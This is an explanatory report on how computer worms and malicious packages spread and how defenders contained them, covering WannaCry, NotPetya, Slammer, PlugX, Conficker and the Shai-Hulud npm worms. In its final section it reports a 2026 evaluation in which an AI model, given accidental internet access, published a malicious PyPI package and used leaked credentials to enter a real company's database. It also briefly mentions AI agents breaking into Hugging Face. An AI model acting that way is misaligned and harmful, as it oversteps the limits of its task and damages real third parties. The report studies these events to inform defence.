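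On 12 March 2023, two days after SVB closed, the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer jointly announced emergency measures, as MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) notes. These included a guarantee for SVB's depositors. Withdrawals later eased at many banks, but customers of First Republic, another Californian bank, pulled out so much money in the days after SVB's failure that it was still in danger in late April, despite $30 billion in deposits from 11 larger banks. The guarantee had not made First Republic's uninsured deposits safe. SVB's losses also remained, and fell partly on the Deposit Insurance Fund, which pays out when US banks fail. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's internal watchdog, classed the fund's loss as material.

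## WannaCry and NotPetya

In 2017, two worms spread around the world through a flaw in Windows for which Microsoft had already released a patch. Both encrypted files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry appeared on 12 May and reached more than 200,000 computers, but a security researcher stopped most new encryption the same day by registering a web domain. NotPetya appeared on 27 June, could not be stopped this way, and caused billions of dollars in damage. Finding the people who released the worms would not have stopped either one from spreading.

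### One web domain

A copy of WannaCry looked for other computers with the same flaw and installed itself on them, without anyone opening an attachment or clicking a link. Each new copy first tried to contact a certain web domain and quit if it got a response. Otherwise, it encrypted the computer's files and began looking for more computers.

For the first few hours nobody owned the domain, so the worm got no response from it. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher who blogs as MalwareTech, then registered it. *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017) describes how he got home at about 2.30 p.m., obtained a copy of the worm, ran it on a test computer and saw it trying to reach an unregistered domain. Registering such domains was routine for him. He had registered several thousand in the previous year, because infected computers then contact the researcher's server, which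 shows where they are.

Hutchins did not know at first that registering the domain had stopped the worm. An employee who looked at the code told him that the registration had set off the encryption, which caused some panic. Hutchins then ran the worm twice. Nothing happened while the domain was reachable, but the worm encrypted the files when he blocked the domain on his test computer.

Internet traffic records indicate that the outbreak began at about 9 a.m. British time. Hutchins registered the domain some time between 2.30 p.m. and 6.23 p.m., when he asked the employee to check the code. The worm had therefore spread freely for about five and a half to nine and a half hours.

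Hutchins thinks WannaCry's developers made the worm stop when a certain domain exists so that it would be harder to study. Researchers run malicious software on isolated computers, some of which answer every web request, even for domains that do not exist. A program can therefore request a nonexistent domain and quit if it gets an answer. Necurs, an older malicious program, checks five random domains for this purpose, but WannaCry's developers wrote the same fixed domain into every copy. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) mentions another theory, that the developers wanted an off switch of their own. It also points out that researchers register suspicious domains so often that somebody was bound to register this one. On either theory, the domain was a flaw in the worm because it let a stranger switch off every copy.

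Arresting the authors at noon that day would have achieved much less, because the copies needed no orders from them and infected computers would have kept looking for others to infect. An arrest could have helped if the authors had told the police about the domain, or if it had kept them from releasing a new version. Hutchins warned that they could remove the check and start again. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes a new version that had appeared by 15 May, much like the old one but with a different domain. Check Point, a security company, registered that domain too, and infected computers were soon contacting it about once a second. A worm that chose new methods as it spread might not have one flaw common to all its copies.

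Registering the domain brought the worm's reproduction number, R, close to zero, because copies that reached it quit without infecting other computers. But this worked only on computers that could reach the domain. If a company's security filter had blocked it as suspicious, the worm would still have encrypted files there, as it did in Hutchins's second test. Somebody also had to keep the domain running. Hutchins's servers came close to their maximum load that afternoon, and he credits Britain's National Cyber Security Centre with making sure nobody mistook the servers for the criminals'.

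### The week in English hospitals

The worm did a great deal of harm in the few hours it spread freely. The National Audit Office, which checks British government spending, covers the effects on the National Health Service (NHS) in England in its *Investigation* (2017). WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It locked staff out of computers and medical equipment at 34 of them. The other 46 did not report an infection, but many had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution, or depended on records held by an infected neighbour. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

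NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments but estimated a true total of about 19,494, because its count left out repeat visits. The cancellations included at least 139 urgent referrals for possible cancer. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. No trust reported harm to a patient, although nobody counted the diverted ambulances. No NHS organisation paid the ransom, and the health department does not know how much the disruption cost.

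The emergency lasted until 19 May, a week after Hutchins registered the domain. Two hospitals were still turning away emergency patients on the fifth day. This was residual harm, since registering the domain did not decrypt files that the worm had already encrypted. Staff had to restore systems and type in what they had written on paper in the meantime.

Registering the domain may have spared trusts that WannaCry reached later in the day. Of the 34 trusts where the worm locked devices, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England, which NHS England believes were hit earlier. In the following months the authorities found 21 more trusts whose computers had contacted the domain but had not locked. If the worm had infected all 21, at least 55 trusts would have been locked out had nobody registered the domain, and each of the extra trusts could have passed the worm on. This is uncertain,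 because some of the 21 may have contacted the domain as part of their own security checks.

Defenders also used the time they gained to protect more machines. The attack came on a Friday, and most family doctors close at weekends. By Sunday evening 44 per cent of practices had installed the fix, so fewer machines would have been susceptible to the worm when practices reopened on Monday, even without the domain.

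### From Ukrainian tax software to global networks

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, traces the NotPetya worm back to M.E.Doc, accounting software that companies across Ukraine used for their tax reports. Hackers from Russian military intelligence had planted a backdoor in the software, and on 27 June 2017 they used it to release the worm into the companies' networks. Many of the computers on those networks belonged to Ukrainian subsidiaries of multinational firms, and the worm spread from there through the firms' internal networks to offices, ports and factories in other countries.

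NotPetya spread between computers in two ways. It exploited a flaw in Windows, using a tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. It also collected passwords from an infected computer's memory, including those of network administrators, and used them to log in to other computers. Microsoft's patch protected a computer against only the first method, so one unpatched computer could expose a whole network of patched ones.

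The attackers needed the backdoor in M.E.Doc only to release the worm. If M.E.Doc's makers had closed it the day before the release, there would have been no outbreak. Closing it an hour after the release would have protected only the companies that had not yet received the worm, and would not have helped a shipping company whose Ukrainian office already had it.

The attackers may have been unable to stop NotPetya once it was spreading. Crosignani and colleagues say that the worm spread beyond its original target inadvertently. Fortune (2018) reported that Britain and the United States officially blamed Russia in February 2018, and that Russia denied responsibility, noting that Russian computers had been infected too. If Britain and the United States were right, NotPetya damaged the attackers' own country, and they would probably have stopped it there if they could.

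NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying it was useless. Criminals who encrypt files for money keep a record of the key that unlocks each victim's files, because nobody would pay them otherwise. NotPetya's makers did not design it to record these keys, so they had none to sell, and police who seized their servers would have found none. It was in effect a wiper disguised as ransomware, and victims could recover their data only from copies the worm had not reached.

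### The bill, and how firm it is

Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and thousands of newspaper articles for firms that NotPetya had hit. They found eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia for which they also had the trading data they needed.

| Company | Business | Reported cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines and vaccines | 670 |
| FedEx | Parcel delivery | 400 |
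| Maersk | Container shipping | 300 |
| Mondelez | Food | 180 |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Household goods | 117 |
| Nuance | Dictation software for hospitals | 92 |
| Beiersdorf | Skin care | 43 |
| WPP | Advertising | 15 |
| Total | | 1,817 |

Much of this money was lost business. Nuance put its lost revenue at $68 million and its repairs at $24 million. Merck could not fill orders for some products, including vaccines. At Maersk, the attack affected loading and unloading at 76 ports, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*. The company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, while its staff handled about 80 per cent of the usual volume by hand. FedEx's European subsidiary still did some of its work manually after six weeks. Losses at companies like these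 depended heavily on how long they took to rebuild their systems, and the attackers had no part in the rebuilding.

The worldwide total is usually put at about $10 billion, a figure generally credited to the White House. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, repeats it as an estimate without a breakdown. The eight companies in the table account for $1.8 billion, which is a reasonable lower limit because it rests on what they told their investors. The rest would have to come from victims missing from the table, including all the firms and public bodies affected in Ukraine, the country NotPetya hit hardest. That is plausible, but nobody can check it without a published calculation, so the $10 billion is better read as a rough indication of scale.

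### Losses among the victims' customers

When a company cannot ship or manufacture, the companies that depend on it are also harmed. Crosignani and colleagues identified 233 customers of the eight firms and compared their profits with those of similar companies that had no such supplier. For example, one maker of medical equipment might ship its goods with Maersk, and an otherwise identical maker might use a rival that NotPetya missed. If their profits moved together before June 2017 and diverged afterwards, the attack is the likely reason.

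The customers' profits as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of what a typical company in the sample earned. The lost profits totaled $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses of the eight firms.

The estimate is imprecise, however. Its standard error is 0.6 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a true drop of about 0.1 to 2.5 points, and the total could be less than $1 billion or as much as $14 billion. Roland (2020), in *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*, reported a much higher figure from an earlier version of the study. Adding $7.3 billion and $1.8 billion gives $9.1 billion, but this doesn't confirm the White House total of $10 billion, because the study leaves out Ukraine and the White House total may not include customers' losses.

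The losses reached the firms' direct customers but did not keep spreading as the worm had. The researchers found no significant effect on the firms' own suppliers or on the customers' customers. Customers with at least five suppliers in the affected industry showed no drop in profits, while those with one to four lost 2.9 points. Customers drew on their savings and bank credit, and did not cut jobs or investment. Liberty Street Economics notes that this was possible because the worm had not hit the banks, and that the outcome could have been much worse if it had.

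Some effects lasted into 2018, when the customers were more likely than similar firms to drop suppliers that NotPetya had hit. *Pirates without Borders* (2023), the version of the study published in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, adds that the customers' new suppliers had stronger cybersecurity.

### What set the ceiling

WannaCry could infect only computers that it could reach over a network and that lacked Microsoft's patch. Microsoft had released the patch in March 2017, two months before the attack, and the NHS's technology agency had twice told trusts to install it. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. About 5 per cent of NHS equipment still used Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped updating. The National Audit Office says that properly managed firewalls, which filter the traffic entering a network, would have protected even unpatched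 computers. The agency had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, so few trusts seem to have been ready.

Counting only unpatched computers would have underestimated how many NotPetya could infect, because it also used stolen passwords to spread to patched ones. Once it was inside a network, every computer that accepted a stolen password was at risk, and the spread was limited only by the extent of the network. The susceptible population for a worm of this kind is therefore better counted in networks.

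Divisions between a company's computer systems, which companies normally pay to remove, also limited the damage. The advertising group WPP lost only $15 million, or about 0.04 per cent of its assets, compared with 0.4 per cent for Maersk. Crosignani and colleagues attribute WPP's small loss to its systems not being fully integrated. Some of the difference must come from the type of business, since an advertising agency can work without its computers more easily than a container port can.

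Surviving backups determined how long the damage lasted. Maersk had 150 domain controllers, the servers that check who may log in to a network and what they may use. The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history*, a column rather than an investigation, recounts that NotPetya corrupted all but one of them, and that Maersk had no other backup. The last one survived because a power cut at an office in Ghana had taken it offline shortly before the worm arrived. Having 150 controllers protects a company well against ordinary breakdowns, which rarely affect all of them on the same day, but it was little protection against a worm that could reach 149 of them.

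Backups lower the cost of each machine a worm infects, but they don't slow its spread. Patches and network boundaries reduce the number of machines infected. Maersk's $300 million in costs, divided among the 49,000 servers and computers it reinstalled, comes to about $6,100 each. If the Ghana server had been online, about as many machines would have been infected, but the cost of each would probably have been much higher.

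### When people are too slow

Hutchins stopped WannaCry while it still had many computers left to infect. If WannaCry had spread as fast as the Slammer worm of 2003, it would have finished hours before he came back from lunch.

Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft database software, began to spread shortly before 5.30 a.m. Greenwich time on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, reconstructed its growth from the traffic it sent to several networks. The best early data came from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin that recorded all incoming traffic. In the first minute, the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red, a worm of 2001. Within ten minutes, Slammer had infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines. The researchers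 recorded about 75,000 infected addresses, but the real number was higher.

If a worm doubles every d minutes, a delay of t minutes multiplies the number of infected machines by 2^(t/d), as long as there are plenty left to infect. The table shows the effect of a delay at each speed.

| Defenders' delay | Growth at Slammer's early speed | Growth at Code Red's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 133 times | 1.02 times |
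| 10 minutes | over 90% of vulnerable machines infected | 1.2 times |
| 1 hour | no growth left | 3.1 times |
| 6 hours | no growth left | about 850 times |

The same arithmetic gives defenders a rough deadline. A worm takes log₂N doublings to grow from one machine to N, so it reaches all of them in about d × log₂N minutes. For Slammer, with 75,000 machines, that is 16.2 doublings, or about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. The real outbreak took several minutes longer because the copies clogged networks and increasingly tried to infect machines that were already infected. For Code Red, which infected 359,000 machines, the deadline is about eleven hours. A team that needs one hour to recognise and block a worm could prevent much of Code Red's spread, but Slammer would have finished spreading before the team could block it.

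Many network operators reacted to Slammer within an hour. Conditions for filtering were good because the worm's traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. The filters relieved the congestion but "did nothing to limit the worm's spread", according to Moore, Paxson and colleagues' *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003). By then almost every susceptible machine was already infected. Finding the worm's author, who left almost no clues, would not have helped either.

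Slammer's traffic alone put cash machines out of order, led airlines to cancel flights and disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle, although the worm did not destroy data. If it had carried a wiper, the only useful defences would have been those already in place, such as automatic filters, offline backups and the patch Microsoft had released six months earlier. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic. The same applies to shutdown procedures, since OpenAI gives its staff half an hour to check an alarm about a suspicious agent, and Slammer infected nine tenths of its victims in ten minutes.

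Speed also makes rarer software worth attacking. If only 20,000 machines on the internet are vulnerable, defenders may catch a slow worm that tries addresses at random before it finds them all. Moore and colleagues estimated that a worm like Slammer could infect a population of that size in under an hour.

### Wipers that spread and wipers placed by hand

KillDisk, the wiper used in the 2015 attack in Ukraine, had much the same effect on a single computer as NotPetya. But it did not spread beyond the machines where the intruders had put it, and neither did the corrupted firmware at the Polish wind and solar farms in 2025.

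Suppose intruders can place a wiper on 20 computers an hour and defenders shut them out after five hours. The intruders have destroyed 100 computers, and the number will not rise. Now suppose the intruders plant a self-spreading wiper on 20 computers, and the number of infected machines doubles every hour. After five hours, 640 are infected. Shutting the intruders out at that point does not slow the spread, and an hour later 1,280 are infected.

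Hand-placed wipers can still do a great deal of damage. An intruder who controls a company's administration system may be able to make every computer on the network run a wiper at once. The backdoor in M.E.Doc gave NotPetya's makers similar access on the scale of a country. An AI system could also break into networks one after another much faster than a human team. The number of computers destroyed before the AI was stopped might then be very large, but it would not grow afterward without a program that copies itself. Defenders would still have to make sure that no wiper was already installed and set to run later.

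The makers of a spreading wiper also lose control over who gets hurt. The 2015 intruders hit only the three companies they chose. NotPetya's makers were aiming at Ukraine but also hit an American vaccine manufacturer, a Danish shipping line and computers in Russia. An attacker who wants to spare anybody has good reason to place wipers by hand, while one who does not care can use a worm to reach far more machines with much less work.

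## PlugX and Conficker after their operators left

WannaCry and NotPetya did most of their damage within days, but the worms PlugX and Conficker stayed on computers for years after their operators had lost or abandoned control. They are therefore direct evidence of what happens when an attacker is gone and the software remains. In 2023 researchers took over an abandoned control address for PlugX and found that copies were still contacting it from about 100,000 internet addresses a day. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, was still on nearly a million computers six years later. Both worms could spread without their operators, but they did little harm once nobody was commanding them.

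### A control address for seven dollars

PlugX is a remote access tool, a program that lets an outsider copy or delete files on someone else's computer. One version, from about 2020, also copies itself onto USB drives and can infect the next computer someone plugs them into. The FBI attributes this version to Mustang Panda, a hacking group that it says the Chinese government paid.

In September 2023, Aimé and Meslay of Sekoia, a French security company, found that no server was responding at the address from which hackers had controlled PlugX. They acquired the address for $7 (*Unplugging PlugX*, 2024). According to The Record, they had expected a few thousand victims, but the server they set up there received about 1,000 requests a second.

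Over the next six months, between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacted the server each day, and more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries contacted it in total. People had carried the worm across borders on USB drives. Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* reports outbreaks in Papua New Guinea and in Ghana, 10,000 miles away.

Taking over the address did not stop PlugX from spreading. WannaCry quit when it reached its domain, but PlugX kept infecting drives whether or not a server responded. The steady daily count is consistent with a reproduction number near 1, with new infections replacing those that disappeared. It is also consistent with a worm that had almost stopped spreading but was rarely removed from the computers it had already infected. The count alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

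### Addresses and machines

The 2.5 million addresses are not a count of infected computers, because internet providers give the same computer different addresses over time. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports the same problem with Conficker. A Dutch customer could keep one address for months, but German providers typically changed a customer's address every 24 hours, so one infected computer in Germany could appear as about 180 addresses in six months.

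Suppose 100,000 computers contacted Sekoia's server every day and each got a new address once a week. Over 26 weeks they would have used

100,000 × 26 = 2.6 million addresses,

which is close to what Sekoia recorded. The daily figure is therefore a better guide to the size of the outbreak, but it can be too low. Some computers are switched off on any given day, and a whole office may share one address. Sekoia also could not see infections on networks without an internet connection, or on USB drives lying in a drawer, as The Hacker News (2024) notes.

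### Permission to clean other people's computers

Sekoia could now send commands to every computer that contacted its server. A single reply from the server could trigger PlugX's built-in command to delete itself from the computer. But this left the USB drive infected, so the owner could reinfect the computer by plugging the drive in again. The researchers also developed a small program to clean any drive connected at the time. The program had to rearrange the drive's folders and delete files the worm had collected there, which they considered very intrusive.

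Either method meant changing strangers' computers without their permission, in many countries, each with its own laws. Security Affairs reported that Sekoia left the decision to national authorities, a process it called "sovereign disinfection". Sekoia built a website where each country's officials could choose which networks to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infections, 22 showed interest in removing them, and ten did so, under the supervision of the Paris prosecutor's office and the French gendarmerie. The server sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, or about 11 per address. Some addresses may have had several computers behind them, and some computers may have been reinfected.

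French authorities began cleaning infected systems in the summer of 2024 and cleaned several thousand in France. The gendarmerie had done similar work before, when it dismantled Retadup, a worm that had infected more than 1,260,000 computers. Legal experts asked at the time which country's law applied to machines scattered around the world, according to InCyber.

In the United States, the FBI obtained its first PlugX warrant on 28 August 2024. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, a sworn statement by an FBI agent, bases the request on a federal rule that lets one judge authorise remote searches of illegally damaged computers across the country if they are in at least five judicial districts. The US Department of Justice (2021) had relied on the same rule to remove hackers' access programs from Microsoft email servers. The FBI tested the PlugX deletion command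 and told the court that the command did not affect legitimate files. It also asked to delay telling the computers' owners, because publicity might prompt the hackers to change the malware.

The FBI needed nine warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. At least 45,000 US addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but many of them may have belonged to the same machines, so these figures don't show what share of infected machines the operation cleaned. In December 2024 the FBI still believed that many American computers had the worm.

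Germany did not send the command. According to heise online's *Botnet Plug-X*, its federal police said they lacked the necessary emergency powers, although they had gone further against an earlier malicious program, Emotet, by running their own clean-up software on victims' machines. Germany's cybersecurity agency instead reported infections to internet providers, which were supposed to inform their customers. In the past, few people have cleaned their computers after such a notice. The agency said, however, that Germany had very few victims by January 2025.

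### Conficker's control domains

Conficker began spreading in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had just patched. In January 2009 a third of Windows computers still lacked the patch. By then a new version could also spread through USB drives and through shared folders with weak passwords.

Each day Conficker generated a list of 250 new web domains and tried to contact them for instructions, whereas PlugX's operators relied on one control address. Conficker's operators had to register only one of the 250 to reach the infected computers, so defenders had to block them all. Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage web domains formed the Conficker Working Group to block the domains.

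The group cut off most of the botnet, the network of infected computers the operators controlled. But in March 2009 two small errors let the operators install a new version on part of the botnet, nearly a million computers according to Dark Reading's *Combating Conficker*. The new version generated 50,000 domains a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. In November 2009 the working group, with more than 300 member organisations, was still registering or blocking all 50,000 every day, according to Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009).

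On 9 April the operators used their remaining access to install a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. Nearly a million people bought it. The working group later reported that it had kept Conficker's creator from benefiting from the worm (Infosecurity Magazine, *Conficker creator confounded, but infections remain, says working group*). The fake antivirus sales suggest this was only partly true, though the group probably prevented many more sales like these.

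### Growth without the operators, then a slow decline

Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker infections in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014, using records from servers that the defenders had placed at the blocked domains. They counted the IP addresses seen in each hour to limit the error from changing addresses. This method misses many computers but still shows whether an outbreak is growing or shrinking.

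Conficker infections kept growing after the operators had lost most of their control. They typically peaked around the end of 2010, so the containment time came more than a year and a half after the operators' last large update. The researchers concluded that the worm had probably run out of vulnerable machines to infect. Microsoft's patch had been available since 2008. Arrests do not explain the peak, because police made them in mid-2011, after the decline had begun.

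After the peak, the number of infected machines fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. If H is the number at the peak, the number t weeks later is

H × e^(−γt),

where γ is the rate of decline. In the median country γ was 0.009 a week. Over 52 weeks this leaves e^(−0.468), or 63 per cent, so infections fell by 37 per cent a year and took about 77 weeks to halve. In the slowest countries they fell by about 23 per cent a year, and in the fastest by more than 50 per cent. The table shows how many infections would remain if each rate continued.

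| Years after the peak | Falling 23% a year | Falling 37% a year | Falling 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 63% | 50% |
| 2 | 59% | 40% | 25% |
| 4 | 35% | 16% | 6% |
| 10 | 7% | 1% | 0.1% |

Nearly a million machines still had Conficker at the end of the study. Working backwards at the median rate of decline gives a peak of a little over five million. The estimate is rough because infections in large countries may have declined faster or slower than the median. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* reports that more than 700,000 infected addresses were still trying to reach the control domains nearly seven years after the worm appeared.

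Conficker was hard to remove partly because it disabled Windows updates and common antivirus programs. In many countries, infections declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, two of the systems Conficker could infect. People with infected computers apparently replaced them more slowly than other people replaced theirs.

### What national clean-up campaigns achieved

Several governments and industry groups set up national centres to help people remove malicious software. Typically, a centre collected data on infected computers, internet providers warned the owners, and a website or call centre helped them clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues compared countries that had these centres, including Germany, Japan and Australia, with the rest.

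The study found no measurable difference in how fast Conficker declined between countries with campaigns and countries without them. The test gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that if the campaigns had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about half the time. Only a handful of countries had campaigns, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's work on Conficker had taken place before the centre opened.

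Providers may have given Conficker low priority because its operators no longer controlled it. Two North American providers that warned their customers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected. But both providers had comparatively few infections at the peak, and Finland, which has run a notification system since 2005, had low infection rates for years. These cases suggest that persistent notification can help, although they don't show how many infections there would have been without it.

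Differences in technological development and in the use of unlicensed software explained 78 per cent of the variation between countries' peaks, after the researchers allowed for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Countries with high rates of unlicensed software had 5.5 times as many infections per vulnerable user as those with low rates, other things being equal. People with unlicensed copies of software often turn off automatic updates because they fear losing access to it, so the researchers recommended installing security updates by default, even on unlicensed copies.

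### Spread without orders and damage without orders

Both worms spread without an operator, but most of the harm they could do was attacker-dependent. PlugX could copy itself to a drive unaided, but someone had to choose which files to steal from a computer and retrieve them. Conficker's operators had to send out the program that sold fake antivirus software.

PlugX and Conficker continued to do some harm. PlugX still copied certain files to a hidden folder on USB drives, where a stranger who picked up the drive might find them. Conficker left computers without updates or antivirus protection. Asghari and colleagues found that 15 per cent of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more recent malicious program, also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6 per cent when they compared the records day by day. Conficker may have made these computers easier to infect, or both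 programs may have reached the same poorly protected machines.

The losses would be much larger if the worm's destructive code also ran without orders, as it did in NotPetya. Suppose a worm infects another 200,000 computers after its operator vanishes. If it only waits for commands, and removing it costs $50 per computer, the additional infections cost $10 million. If every copy instead erases the disk by itself, at a cost of $1,000 per computer to the owner, the total is $200 million.

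A worm that erased disks would probably not survive for six years. Owners would notice the damage, and a computer that no longer starts cannot infect others. PlugX and Conficker lasted partly because their victims had little reason to look for them. Most of the damage from a worm that acts on its own would come long before a clean-up like the one for PlugX, where the FBI got its first warrant eleven months after Sekoia took over the control address.

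### When someone else takes command

Someone else can take control of a worm after its operator leaves. SecurityWeek reported Sekoia's warning that anyone who took over PlugX's control server, or could intercept its traffic, could send the infected computers any command. The worm could not reliably check who sent its commands. This weakness let the researchers remove it, but for $7 a criminal could have used it to install a wiper on tens of thousands of machines.

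The original operators may also return. Aimé and Meslay wrote that the PlugX botnet could be considered "dead", but in late 2024 the FBI feared that the hackers would modify the malware if they learned of the clean-up. Conficker's operators regained access after the working group's two errors. Shutting down an AI that had built such a botnet would therefore stop the theft only while defenders controlled the addresses or domains through which the worm received commands. Without that control, another copy of the AI or an unrelated criminal could resume the attack with all the computers still infected.

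Keeping that control costs money for years, since someone has to run the servers and renew the registrations. Asghari and colleagues recommended that clean-up campaigns help pay for it.

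## Malicious software packages: the Claude test incident and the Shai-Hulud worms

PlugX and Conficker survived on computers that no single organisation controlled, but a malicious software package spreads through a public registry whose operator can remove it for everyone at once. Packages are pieces of code that programmers build into their own programs. Python programmers get most of theirs from a registry called PyPI, and JavaScript programmers use npm. In 2026 an AI model published a malicious package on PyPI during a test that went wrong. The package ran on 15 real systems and spread no further. The Shai-Hulud worms, which first appeared on npm in September 2025, used each victim's own packages to reach more victims. Some versions could also erase a victim's files when someone cancelled a stolen password.

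### An hour on PyPI

Anthropic was testing one of its AI models, Claude Mythos 5, on a hacking exercise. The model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercise, had left the connection open.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model then found a document telling the fictional company's new programmers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI. It planned to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the company to install it. A PyPI account required an email address, and the model spent much of the session trying to get one. It looked for money to pay for a phone number, failed, and eventually found a free email service that PyPI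 accepted.

Fifteen real systems then installed the package and ran its hidden code. Anthropic later said it believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

PyPI's own security systems removed the package within about an hour. The run ended when the session timed out, while the model was preparing another malicious package. Anthropic gives no clock time for either event, and the AI Incident Database (2026) falls back on 30 July, the day of the disclosure, as the incident's date. But the order can be estimated, because Anthropic numbers the model's actions up to 1,881. Real machines had installed the package by about action 1,450, which leaves 431 actions. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took between roughly 10 and 34 hours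 of active work. At an even pace, the last 431 actions would have taken at least

431 ÷ 1,881 × 10 hours = 2.3 hours,

and at most 7.8 hours. PyPI therefore probably removed the package before the run ended.

It is unclear from the published record whether any system executed the package after the run ended. If PyPI had already removed it, a later execution would have required a copy downloaded before the removal. The date is also uncertain because, as the security company Corgea (2026) points out, Anthropic did not name the package. Outside researchers have suggested a candidate, but Anthropic has not confirmed the match. OSV's *MAL-2026-5755* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, dates that candidate to 14 June.

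Nobody at Anthropic knew about the package while it was online. The company began searching its records on 23 July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. As at Hugging Face, a defence that used no information about the attacker had already ended part of the harm.

### Why the package left only residual harm

If the session had timed out just after the model published the package, the same scanners would have installed it until PyPI removed it, and the leaked login details would still have reached the collection point the model had set up. But the model would not have been running to use them, so the database break-in was attacker-dependent harm. The leaked details are residual harm, since anyone who has them can use them until their owner changes them.

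Nothing in this incident was self-propagating. The package collected credentials but did not publish copies of itself from the 15 systems, so its reproduction number, R, was zero. The model was preparing a second package, but this was a new attempt by the attacker, and the end of the session prevented it.

Telling the model to stop would have been a less reliable way to end its part in the attack. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with a reminder added to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder came just before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder was three turns old. Anthropic at first attributed the incident mainly to the model's belief that everything was simulated, and later called the model's reasoning biased. When separate copies of the model received the evidence piece by piece, they judged 79 per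 cent of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had said so about 1 per cent of the time during the run.

### How stolen publishing rights create more infections

Package maintainers often keep tokens on their computers. A token is a long password that lets software publish new versions in the maintainer's name. The Shai-Hulud worms steal these tokens. When a maintainer installs an infected package, the worm finds the packages that person can publish, adds itself to them and releases them as new versions, as SecurityWeek's *640 NPM Packages Infected in New ‘Shai-Hulud’ Supply Chain Attack* explains. Anyone who installs one of these versions runs the worm, and if that person is also a maintainer, the worm can repeat the process with their packages.

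The worm spreads without the original attackers' involvement. Trend Micro traces the first outbreak to an email, disguised as an npm security alert, that tricked one developer into giving up login details. After that, the worm spread using its victims' tokens, so the attackers didn't need to send more emails. The worm can't spread from a computer that has no publishing token, although it can still steal other passwords from it.

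The reproduction number for such a worm depends on how long each infected package stays online:

R = packages infected per maintainer × installs per package before removal × share of installs on another maintainer's computer.

For example, suppose the worm infects five packages per maintainer, each package gets 100 installs an hour, and one install in 500 is on another maintainer's computer. Each hour the infected packages stay online then adds 5 × 100 ÷ 500 = 1 to R. If the registry removes them all within half an hour, R is 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. If removal takes two and a half hours, R is 2.5. These figures are invented, and real ones vary enormously because a few packages have far more users than the rest.

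The worm also does harm that doesn't depend on the attackers or on further copies. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the worm posted stolen credentials publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Anyone who found them there could use them, even if the police had already arrested the worm's makers.

### A year of returns

Krebs on Security reported that at least 187 npm packages had been infected by 16 September 2025, including several from the security company CrowdStrike. A week later, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an official US alert, put the number at over 500.

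The worm came back two months later. CyberScoop reports that infected packages began appearing on a Friday and that Charlie Eriksen, of the security company Aikido, discovered them late that Sunday. They had therefore been available for about two days, which at the rates in the example above would give an R of about 48, far too high for a takedown to keep up with the spread. CyberScoop counted almost 500 infected packages, and SecurityWeek about 640.

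The November wave also exposed more than 26,000 repositories (GitHub's term for project folders) in less than a day. The number of victims was much smaller. According to The Hacker News (2025), the security company Wiz found over 25,000 affected repositories belonging to about 350 users, or roughly 70 per user. Wiz also saw about 1,000 new repositories every half hour. That rate was steady rather than accelerating, but with so many repositories per victim, it is a poor measure of how fast the worm was reaching new people.

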